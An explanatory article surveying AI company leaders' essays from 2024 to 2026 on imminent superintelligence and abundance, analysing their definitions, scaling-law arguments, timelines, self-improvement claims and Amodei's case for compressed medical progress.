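# AI company leaders' essays on imminent superintelligence and abundance

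## The essays, their authors and the terms they use

Since September 2024, the heads of several leading AI companies have written essays about how they expect their technology to change the world. They argue that AI far more capable than people may be only years away, and that it could cure diseases, speed up science and make many goods cheap. They all name dangers too, but they disagree about what the dangers are and how much space to give them. Each author runs either a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, or a large technology firm that wants to build such a lab.

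The best-known essays are by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman is co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and publishes on a personal blog. *The Intelligence Age* (2024) came first and suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He followed it with four more posts in 2025, *Reflections*, *Three Observations*, *The Gentle Singularity* and *Abundant Intelligence*. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and has done research in biology and neuroscience. He was known mainly for warning about AI when he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay on its potential benefits. He later wrote a counterpart on its risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

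Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. It is barely a page long and signed "Mark". His later essay on the subject, *The Future is for Everyone*, is about ten times as long. Axios covered it in August 2026 under the headline *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, joined Microsoft in March 2024. At first, the company's deal with OpenAI limited what he could do there, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) recount in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. His essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), announced a new team with fewer such limits.

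Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. For most of this period he gave his view of the future in interviews. In February 2026 he described a world of "radical abundance" on a Fortune podcast, which Lichtenberg (2026) wrote up, and in June he looked back on DeepMind's plans in a conversation at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (2024), a short op-ed he wrote with his Google colleague James Manyika, was mostly about AI as an instrument for scientists. He did not publish an essay of his own on the whole subject until July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* discusses abundance in a few paragraphs and mostly proposes an American standards body to test models before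 release.

| Date | Author | Title | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | Altman | *The Intelligence Age* | Why more computing power should lead to superintelligence, and then to shared prosperity |
| October 2024 | Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Health, the mind, poverty, government and work in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |
| January 5, 2025 | Altman | *Reflections* | OpenAI's first nine years, Altman's brief firing in 2023, and the company's turn toward superintelligence |
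| February 9, 2025 | Altman | *Three Observations* | What AI capability costs, how fast the price falls, and why investment should keep growing |
| June 10, 2025 | Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* | A takeoff that has already begun and will feel manageable to the people living through it |
| July 30, 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | *Personal Superintelligence* | A superintelligent assistant for each person, in place of centrally directed automation |
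| September 23, 2025 | Altman | *Abundant Intelligence* | A plan to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week |
| November 6, 2025 | Suleyman | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Specialized, limited systems that stay under human control |
| July 14, 2026 | Hassabis | *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | A testing regime for the years before AGI |
| August 2026 | Zuckerberg, Meta | *The Future is for Everyone* | Wide distribution of superintelligence as the basis of both prosperity and safety |

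### Who reads them

People who don't build AI models read these essays because the authors can act on what they predict. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* covered *Reflections* because, it said, OpenAI had a very good chance of reaching AGI first, which made its chief executive's words important. Officials are also part of the audience. Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials before he published, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

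Few firm readership figures are available. In April 2026, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* put the audience of *The Gentle Singularity* at nearly 600,000 people. Altman's blog displays upvotes, not reader counts: 7,429 for that post, 7,725 for *Reflections* and 1,444 for *Three Observations*. If the Ars Technica figure is right, roughly one reader in eighty upvoted *The Gentle Singularity*. The same ratio would give *Reflections* a slightly larger audience and *Three Observations* a much smaller one, but this is guesswork because the ratio may vary from post to post.

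Far more people probably heard the claims second hand. Fortune reported the "few thousand days" line the day after Altman posted it, in Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). Nine months later, Fortune (2025) described the opening of *The Gentle Singularity* as "hotly debated on social media". OpenAI bought its first television advertisement for the Super Bowl of February 2025 and explained the purchase in a statement that used Altman's phrase in its title, *Introducing the Intelligence Age*.

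Many of these readers were hostile. The Ars Technica writer compared Altman's statements to a teenager's first science-fiction novel. Three days after *The Intelligence Age* appeared, the artist Ben Grosser printed it out and blacked out nearly everything except words about growth, such as "more", "scale" and "accelerated". He called it *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser* (2024). In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites Amodei's essay as an example of the imagery that AI firms use to sell the idea of AGI. By the time Zuckerberg's second essay came out, Tom's Guide's *I read Mark Zuckerberg’s AI manifesto, so you don’t have to* treated AI manifestos by executives as an established genre that fascinates some readers and strikes others as fantasy.

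### What the terms mean

**AGI**, short for artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In *Three Observations*, Altman called it "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is a lower bar, since the system need only match humans rather than surpass them, and only in many fields rather than generally. He was careful partly because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has its own definitions, and he wrote in a footnote that he did not intend to alter or interpret them.

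Hassabis's definition is more demanding. He and Manyika described AGI as a system able to perform "almost any cognitive task at a human level", and by 2026 his wording was "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". Suleyman reports, without quite adopting, a common definition of AGI as the point at which AI can match people "at all tasks". These differences matter when comparing forecasts. In June 2025 Altman wrote as though the world already had "something close to AGI". Thirteen months and several generations of models later, Hassabis still placed AGI a few years in the future. They may disagree about the technology, but much of the gap could come from how each defines AGI.

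Amodei dislikes the term and avoids it. In a footnote quoted in the blog post *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*, he complains that it is imprecise and has gathered hype and science-fiction baggage. He writes instead of **powerful AI**, which Amodei defines by six properties:

1. It is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels.
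2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable people.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, checking back when something is unclear, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
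5. The computing power that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or slow software may hold them back.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summarizes the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition is unusually concrete for this literature, and his predictions about medicine and growth depend on it, because they all run for five to ten years from the day such a system exists. The first four properties describe one copy of the system, while the fifth depends as much on how many chips a company owns as on how clever its model is. A model could also easily meet only half of a single item, by proving open theorems while still writing mediocre novels. Amodei gives no rule for partial cases,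 so anyone judging whether powerful AI has arrived has to decide whether all six properties must hold at once.

**Superintelligence** here means AI well beyond the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Powerful AI, which outdoes Nobel winners in most fields, is at the lower edge of that range or just below it. Altman uses the word constantly without defining it. He comes closest in *Reflections*, which describes superintelligent tools speeding up discovery well beyond what people could manage alone. Suleyman defines it as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks and has an open-ended ability to learn how to learn. He says Microsoft would rather build "humanist superintelligence", which has little autonomy and tends toward a single domain, so a system could be superhuman at medicine and useless at everything else. His leading example is a Microsoft diagnosis system called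 MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of the difficult published cases in the New England Journal of Medicine, where, by his account, doctors top out at about 20%.

Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is instead a product, an assistant that knows its user well and helps with that person's goals. His 2025 essay describes who would hold it and what it would be for, but gives no test of how capable it must be. So when three executives write that superintelligence is in sight, one may mean a general intellect beyond any person, another a system that is very good at diagnosis, and the third an assistant that runs on a pair of glasses.

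**Transformative AI** is a researchers' term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects rather than its abilities, so a fairly narrow AI could qualify if it changed enough, while a highly capable one that nobody used would not. Hassabis expects AGI to pass this threshold easily and guesses that its impact will be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", which taken literally is a hundred times the rate of change.

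Such large claims resemble an older argument, the pivotal-century thesis, which is that this century may matter more than any other because AI could determine whether humanity's long-run future goes well or badly. Its proponents have mostly based their case on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

**Scaling laws** are measured regularities by which AI models improve predictably as computing power and data grow. Altman's version, in *Three Observations*, is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He counts as resources chiefly the data, the computing power spent on training, and the computing power spent when the model answers. Written out, with *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* for some constant, the claim is

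*I* ≈ *k* · log₁₀ *R*

Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds *k* to intelligence. Adding another *k* takes a total of 100 units, and a third takes 1,000. Each equal gain therefore requires ten times the resources, which is why Altman's posts move so quickly from intelligence to infrastructure. His formula is looser than the research behind it. Researchers originally measured a model's error in predicting text, which falls along a smooth curve as resources grow. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and although most people in the industry treat a fall in that error as a rise in intelligence, the curves do not prove that it is one.

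**Alignment** means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman asks for a robust guarantee that AI systems will act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, since they serve what users want in the moment at the expense of what they want from their lives. Suleyman sets a lower standard for alignment, that a system "care" enough about people not to harm them, but he also asks for containment, meaning security and control that hold regardless of what the system cares about. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer on how to guarantee either for a system that keeps getting smarter.

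Zuckerberg rejects the collective version. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He would instead give everyone one and let them check each other. This is a fair objection to Altman's wording, which doesn't explain who "we" are. It has much less force against Suleyman's, because people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that they don't want an AI to harm them, and giving a billion people their own assistants would not make the assistants safer if each one harmed people.

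## Why the leaders say superintelligence is near

None of the leaders has written out the full case for a short timeline. Amodei said in 2024 that the question could fill its own essay, and repeated this in January 2026 before giving it a few paragraphs. Across their posts, Amodei and Altman argue that AI models have improved predictably as companies gave them more computing power and data, and should keep improving if companies continue to do so. Today's models can also help build their successors, which should speed up progress further. On this reasoning, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything is years away rather than decades.

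### The record so far

Altman's historical argument is that deep learning worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that people devoted more and more resources to it. Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks on data until they pick up the patterns in it. Models improved while companies were spending more and more on them, so this record doesn't show what would happen if spending levelled off.

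Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the public swings between believing AI is "hitting a wall" and getting excited about a new breakthrough, while AI's abilities have shown "a smooth, unyielding increase." He notes that AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand it almost all their coding. He concludes that if this exponential growth continues, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years.

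He grants that the exponential may not continue. But his conclusion also assumes, without saying so, that the trend he describes in skills researchers "are able to measure" holds for all other skills. It is much harder to measure whether a model can tell which research problem deserves a year of work, so nobody has a long curve to extend for that skill.

Altman and Amodei also describe past progress in ways that sound incompatible. Altman's formula implies diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". Both can be right, because intelligence has no natural unit. One popular substitute is the length of task a model can finish alone, measured by how long the task would take a skilled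 person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report on how the company uses its own models, gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later and 12 hours for one a year after that. The task length in hours has grown exponentially, but the number of times it has doubled has grown in something closer to a straight line.

Anthropic says these task lengths now double about every four months, instead of every seven as before. At the faster rate, a task length of 12 hours in early 2026 would grow to 96 hours a year later, or 12 working days. At the slower rate, it would grow to 39 hours, or about one working week. The company's forecast that AI could take on weeks of work in 2027 therefore depends on the faster rate. The task lengths in its three examples grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so by themselves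 they show very fast growth but no acceleration.

The measure is also weaker than it sounds. According to a footnote by Amodei, METR, the research organization behind the measure, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of work with 50% reliability, meaning it failed half the time on tasks of that length.

### Altman's "Three Observations"

The closest thing to a worked argument is *Three Observations*, in which Altman makes three claims about the economics of AI:

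- A model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its resources.
- The price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The value to society of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential".

There are measurements behind the claims about resources and price, though Altman stretches both. The claim about value is an assertion.

Together, the logarithm and the falling price have a surprising consequence for anyone with a fixed budget. Call the budget *B*. After *t* years of tenfold price cuts, the same money buys 10ᵗ times as many resources, so

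*I* ≈ *k* · log₁₀(*B* · 10ᵗ) = *k* · (log₁₀ *B* + *t*)

Intelligence rises by one step, *k*, each year without any extra spending. The buyer could also stay at the old level and use ten times as much of it. Here is what happens to a budget of $1,000 that buys 1,000 tasks today:

| Years from now | Tasks at today's level that $1,000 buys | Or: gain in intelligence on 1,000 tasks | Cost of that gain if prices had not fallen |
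|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 step | $10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 steps | $100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 steps | $1,000,000 |

Nearly all of this comes from the price cuts. Altman compares them with Moore's law, the doubling of computer power every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. If AI prices fell only that fast, gaining one step on a fixed budget would take about five years.

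Altman's evidence for the tenfold rate is that the price per token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only 18- to 32-fold over those 15 to 18 months, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at the tenfold rate. His evidence is also a single comparison between prices that his own company set, and a company can cut its prices without cutting its costs. Most importantly, the figure is for using AI, not for training it. The table therefore applies to customers, who can reach the next step only if some lab has already paid to train a better model.

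Whether labs should pay for each step depends on the claim about value, because each step costs ten times as much as the one before. If each step only doubled the value of the result, three steps would multiply the cost by 1,000 and the value by eight, and investors would soon stop. Value would have to grow tenfold with each step just to keep pace with cost. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten and every further step is a better deal than the last. Altman therefore sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

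He offers no figures for it. He asks readers to imagine a software agent about as good as an engineer with a few years' experience, and then a thousand or a million of them. This example shows what many copies of a cheap, fairly modest AI might be worth, but gives little evidence about the value of making each copy smarter. The falling price also gives buyers who don't need to be first a reason to wait, since they would pay a tenth as much a year later.

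Critics have disputed the claim about value. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording argues that physical inputs don't grow the way intelligence does. Someone still has to examine the patient and perform the surgery, and new cures need trials on human subjects. If physical capacity stays fixed, the returns to adding intelligence level off. An essay in Asia Times argues that the limit is the information available. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely capable model can extract only what is there. The essay gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but only sensible about where to have lunch.

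Altman has a partial answer to Kording in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. Physical capacity would then grow too. But he describes only what would happen if robots could do all this, and robots can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. The lunch example is a weaker objection to his claim, which needs only some fields to have a high ceiling, and science may well be one.

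### How long is "a few thousand days"?

Altman published the phrase "a few thousand days" on September 23, 2024. Counting from that date, 1,000 days ends in June 2027, 2,000 in March 2030, and 3,000 in December 2032. If "a few" can mean five, the range extends to June 2038.

Readers interpreted Altman's "a few thousand days" differently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* put a thousand days at about 2.7 years and contrasted this with the five years it said most experts gave. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI and supercomputing, took the phrase to mean the shorter end of a decade. Lockwood's reading seems better, because "a few thousand" probably means at least two thousand in ordinary English.

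Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence in a few thousand days is "possible", that "it may take longer", and that he is confident of getting there. His prediction would be correct whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2050. It would be wrong only if superintelligence never arrived, which nobody can confirm by any particular date. Still, the sentence suggests that he takes the early 2030s seriously.

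### The dated predictions

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman was more specific about the next few years. He gave one milestone for each year from 2025 to 2027, with decreasing confidence: 2025 "has seen" agents that can do real cognitive work, 2026 "will likely see" systems that can figure out novel insights, and 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world. He was less specific about superintelligence, writing that humanity was close to building it but giving no date.

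| Written | Author | Prediction | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | "Possible"; may take longer |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | "Could"; may take much longer |
| February 2025 | Altman, *Three Observations* | By 2035, anyone can command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 | "Should" |
| June 2025 | Altman | Agents in 2025 | None |
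| June 2025 | Altman | Novel insights in 2026 | "Likely" |
| June 2025 | Altman | Robots in 2027 | "May" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI in 1 to 2 years | "Could"; "very strong chance" within a few years |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI builds its successor by itself in 1 to 2 years | "May" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI, if scaling laws hold for a year or two more | "Likely" |

Altman gives a year for each of his three milestones but doesn't define what would count as reaching them. He doesn't say how big an insight has to be, or how much of it the system has to find without help. Robots were already welding cars in 2025, so he presumably meant more general ones, but he doesn't say how general.

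In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and attributed this to the 2024 essay, but one to two years from January 2026 is early 2027 to early 2028. By June the same span ran from mid-2027 to mid-2028. His earliest date had moved back by about a year and a half in 20 months, while his wording grew firmer, from "could" to "likely". These statements are consistent because "as early as" gives the soonest plausible date, not the expected one, but this also makes the headline year a poor guide to what he thought most probable. His claim of a "very strong chance" within a few years is more useful, because that claim would look bad if powerful AI hadn't arrived by about 2030.

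### AI that speeds up AI research

The leaders expect faster progress than the steady gains scaling alone would bring, because AI can now do some of the research that makes AI better. In June 2025, Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. People were using AI tools to find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware, and those would produce better tools. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". That is true, but his evidence that research could speed up so much was that scientists reported being two or three times more productive, well short of the 10 or 120 times it would require.

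Amodei was more cautious about this in 2024. He based his caution on the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much added intelligence improves or speeds up a task when all else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, as he put it in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He applied this idea to self-improvement in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. AI would keep getting smarter quickly, and then factors other than intelligence would limit what it could achieve.

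According to the footnote, even a much smarter AI will have to wait for cells to grow and for machines to be delivered, so science outside AI will speed up less than the AI does. The footnote doesn't include a prediction that the loop itself will be slow.

By 2026 Amodei had moved self-improvement from a footnote to the center of his case. In January he wrote that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's work on its next models, and that it might be only one to two years from building a successor on its own. In June he added that AI building better AI "may supercharge" economic growth. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed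 limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He said AI couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon.

On the speed of AI itself, he has changed his emphasis enormously without contradicting the footnote. His June remark about growth does depart from it, because growth is an effect outside AI, and he had expected other bottlenecks to hold back such effects. Yet he hasn't dropped the idea of bottlenecks. In another footnote, from January, he says many of the consequences for society may come a few years after the technology.

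Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence for the loop. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company suspects that estimate was also too high.

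The tests of research skill are more impressive. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

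People are still best at choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April. These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the researcher could have done better in every case, so the rise over five months is more informative than the level.

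If people do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. That limit is five times as fast for a 20% share and twenty times for a 5% share. Anthropic's conservative case, in which choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, therefore allows research to go more than ten times as fast. The real limit is lower, because experiments take time and computing power even when no person is involved.

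*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that self-improvement might speed up progress for a while and then stop. Suppose each improvement leads to another 80% as large. The improvements then add up to five times the first one, and progress from the loop ends there. If each leads to another 120% as large, the improvements keep growing until something else limits them. Nobody has measured that percentage for AI research, and the fourfold rise in output in Anthropic's figures is compatible with either case.

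*Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* argues, as one of its philosophical objections, that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in performance. Altman has in effect already accepted this, since his first observation describes the same relationship. The critics see it as a reason to expect a slowdown, but Altman sees it as a reason to invest because of his unmeasured claim about value.

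Anthropic concedes that its curves could flatten. More data and computing power may not produce good research judgment, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. The supply of chips and electricity could also fall short. The company thinks a stall is unlikely, mainly because none of its curves has flattened so far.

### What exactly is near

The leaders' arguments shift between different kinds of AI. In 2024 Altman wrote about superintelligence, which OpenAI had earlier described as "vastly smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat. Five months later his main example was an agent that "will not have the biggest new ideas" and needs a lot of supervision. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which shows its influence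 rather than its intelligence.

Amodei is more careful, but he also shifts between standards. His January essay gives the same timeline of one to two years for powerful AI, which need only outdo Nobel winners in most fields, and for AI that is "more capable than everyone", which is a higher bar. Readers have stretched his words further. Lockwood's notes list him as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026", but Amodei had written only about powerful AI.

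Forecasters outside the labs split the path to superintelligence into stages. The AI Futures Project's model has one milestone for AI that matches the best people at AI research and another for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The second is close to what Amodei means by powerful AI. Most of the leaders' evidence, on coding, mathematics and long tasks, is about progress toward these two milestones. Beyond them there is no human performance to measure against, and the scaling curves don't show how much further intelligence can go. Altman says "we are about to find out" how far past the human level AI can go, but concedes that nobody knows.

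## Amodei's argument for a century of medical progress in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* covers economic growth in poor countries and the future of work, but its most careful argument is about medicine. He predicts that biologists will make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and calls this the "compressed 21st century".

If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, the earliest date Amodei gives, the medical progress he predicts would be due between 2031 and 2036. Each year of delay makes both dates a year later, so slow medical progress before powerful AI arrives isn't evidence against his prediction.

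### How much more intelligence helps

Amodei begins by rejecting two extreme views. The first is that a superior AI would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within seconds or days. He replies that hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. The opposite view is that progress already depends so heavily on data and social factors that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct experiments as well as analyze the results.

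To work out where the truth lies between these views, he turns to the marginal returns to intelligence, a concept modeled on the way economists measure what one more worker adds. If *Q* is how much of a task gets done in a year, *I* is the intelligence applied to it, and everything else stays fixed, then

marginal return to intelligence = change in *Q* / change in *I*

When the ratio is close to zero, something other than intelligence limits the task, such as the lack of planes in Amodei's air force example. Nobody can calculate the ratio without a unit of intelligence, so in practice he uses it to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

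Amodei then lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves:

| Limiting factor | Why more intelligence may not help | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and hardware take their own time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Developing a cancer cure may take some minimum time, however smart the developer |
| Need for data | Reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody has made | Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
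| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially | Even very powerful AI could predict the motion of three orbiting bodies only slightly further ahead than today's computers |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments are slow to change | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators |
| Physical laws | Some limits are absolute | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy |

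He expects most of these limits to loosen because AI can help overcome them, and he treats only the laws of physics as permanent. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help design a better system of clinical trials. This makes his framework hard to refute, since he can answer almost any bottleneck a critic names by saying that AI will eventually get around it. He agrees that the important question is how fast and in what order this would happen, but he doesn't estimate a rate for any of the five limits.

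### From one big discovery a year to ten

Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are data, the speed of experiments and the complexity of living things, and that human constraints become important once trials begin. Biologists often object that AI can analyze data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do more than analysis. It would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents new methods, and directs laboratory robots or people as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

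His main claim is that biology makes about one major discovery a year, and that these few discoveries "arguably" drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include CRISPR, which edits chosen genes, optogenetics, which makes neurons fire by shining light on them, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a target such as cancer. He believes there could be at least ten times as many such discoveries if there were many more talented researchers, for three reasons:

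- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search.
- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often start out small and unpromising, so ingenuity seems to matter more than massive funding.

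These reasons make his claim plausible, but they don't support any particular number. Researchers may succeed repeatedly partly because one big discovery brings them money, equipment and good students. The delays are better evidence, though some had little to do with a shortage of intelligence. Amodei says a lack of support from other scientists delayed promising work such as mRNA vaccines. Somebody already had the idea for those vaccines, and the obstacle was what he elsewhere calls a constraint from humans.

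The schizophrenia drug xanomeline trospium fits his argument better. As Dattani and Trefethen explain on their podcast about medical innovation, researchers tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but shelved it because it caused vomiting and stomach pain. It reached patients only in 2024, after other researchers paired it with trospium, which blocks its effects outside the brain. A smarter researcher could plausibly have thought of the combination many years sooner.

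The figure of "50 to 100 years of progress" comes from assuming that biologists would make ten major discoveries a year, or 50 in five years and 100 in ten. But if these discoveries drive only about half of progress, the other half has to speed up too for the estimate to hold. If half of biology moved ten times as fast and the rest kept its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and five to ten years would bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. Amodei addresses this by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. This may be true of laboratory science, which depends on good tools, but it is less obviously true of testing and manufacturing drugs.

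Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both would require progress at least a hundred times as fast as today's, but a fixed delay makes the one-year case harder. Experiments and new equipment take time, and scientists have to go through several rounds of both to learn things they couldn't have deduced. If the delay is one year, there would be no results within a one-year period, while a ten-year period would still include nine productive years.

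### Slow steps and parallel projects

Slow steps limit biology much as the work left to people limits AI research. Let *s* be the share of research time that nothing can shorten, and suppose AI makes the rest go *k* times as fast. A project that used to take one year then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* years, so

total speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

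| Share of time nothing can shorten | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 9% | 5.5 times | 10.1 times | 11.1 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Amodei says powerful AI would work up to 100 times as fast as people. Even at that top speed, a tenfold gain requires *s* to be below about 9%, or 33 days of unavoidable waiting in a one-year project. Biology often involves far more waiting. Amodei himself says animal experiments can take months and human ones years. If a two-year project includes a six-month mouse study that nothing can shorten, *s* is 25% and the project can go at most four times as fast.

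Amodei answers that many projects can run at once because most big discoveries don't depend on one another. The formula covers only how long one project takes. If each project with a mouse study goes 3.9 times as fast, biologists need to run only about 2.6 times as many at once to get ten times as many discoveries a year. This is a good reply to the claim that the formula alone disproves his prediction.

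Running projects in parallel doesn't help when one discovery needs the tools or knowledge from another. If each step in a chain takes at least three years, no more than three steps fit into a decade, however many laboratories are working. Millions of copies of an AI could plan a million experiments, but running them would still require mice, equipment and space. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could choose and design experiments better, so each discovery might need fewer of them.

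Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that the main problem is resources, because the world economy is too small to provide the infrastructure that transformative medicine would need. If they are right, a country of geniuses working only on biology would lack laboratories and hospitals long before it ran out of ideas.

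### What the decade would bring

Amodei says his list of expected results rests on no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He offers it to show how radical the change could be. On physical health, he expects:

- prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, with fast-evolving hospital bacteria a possible exception
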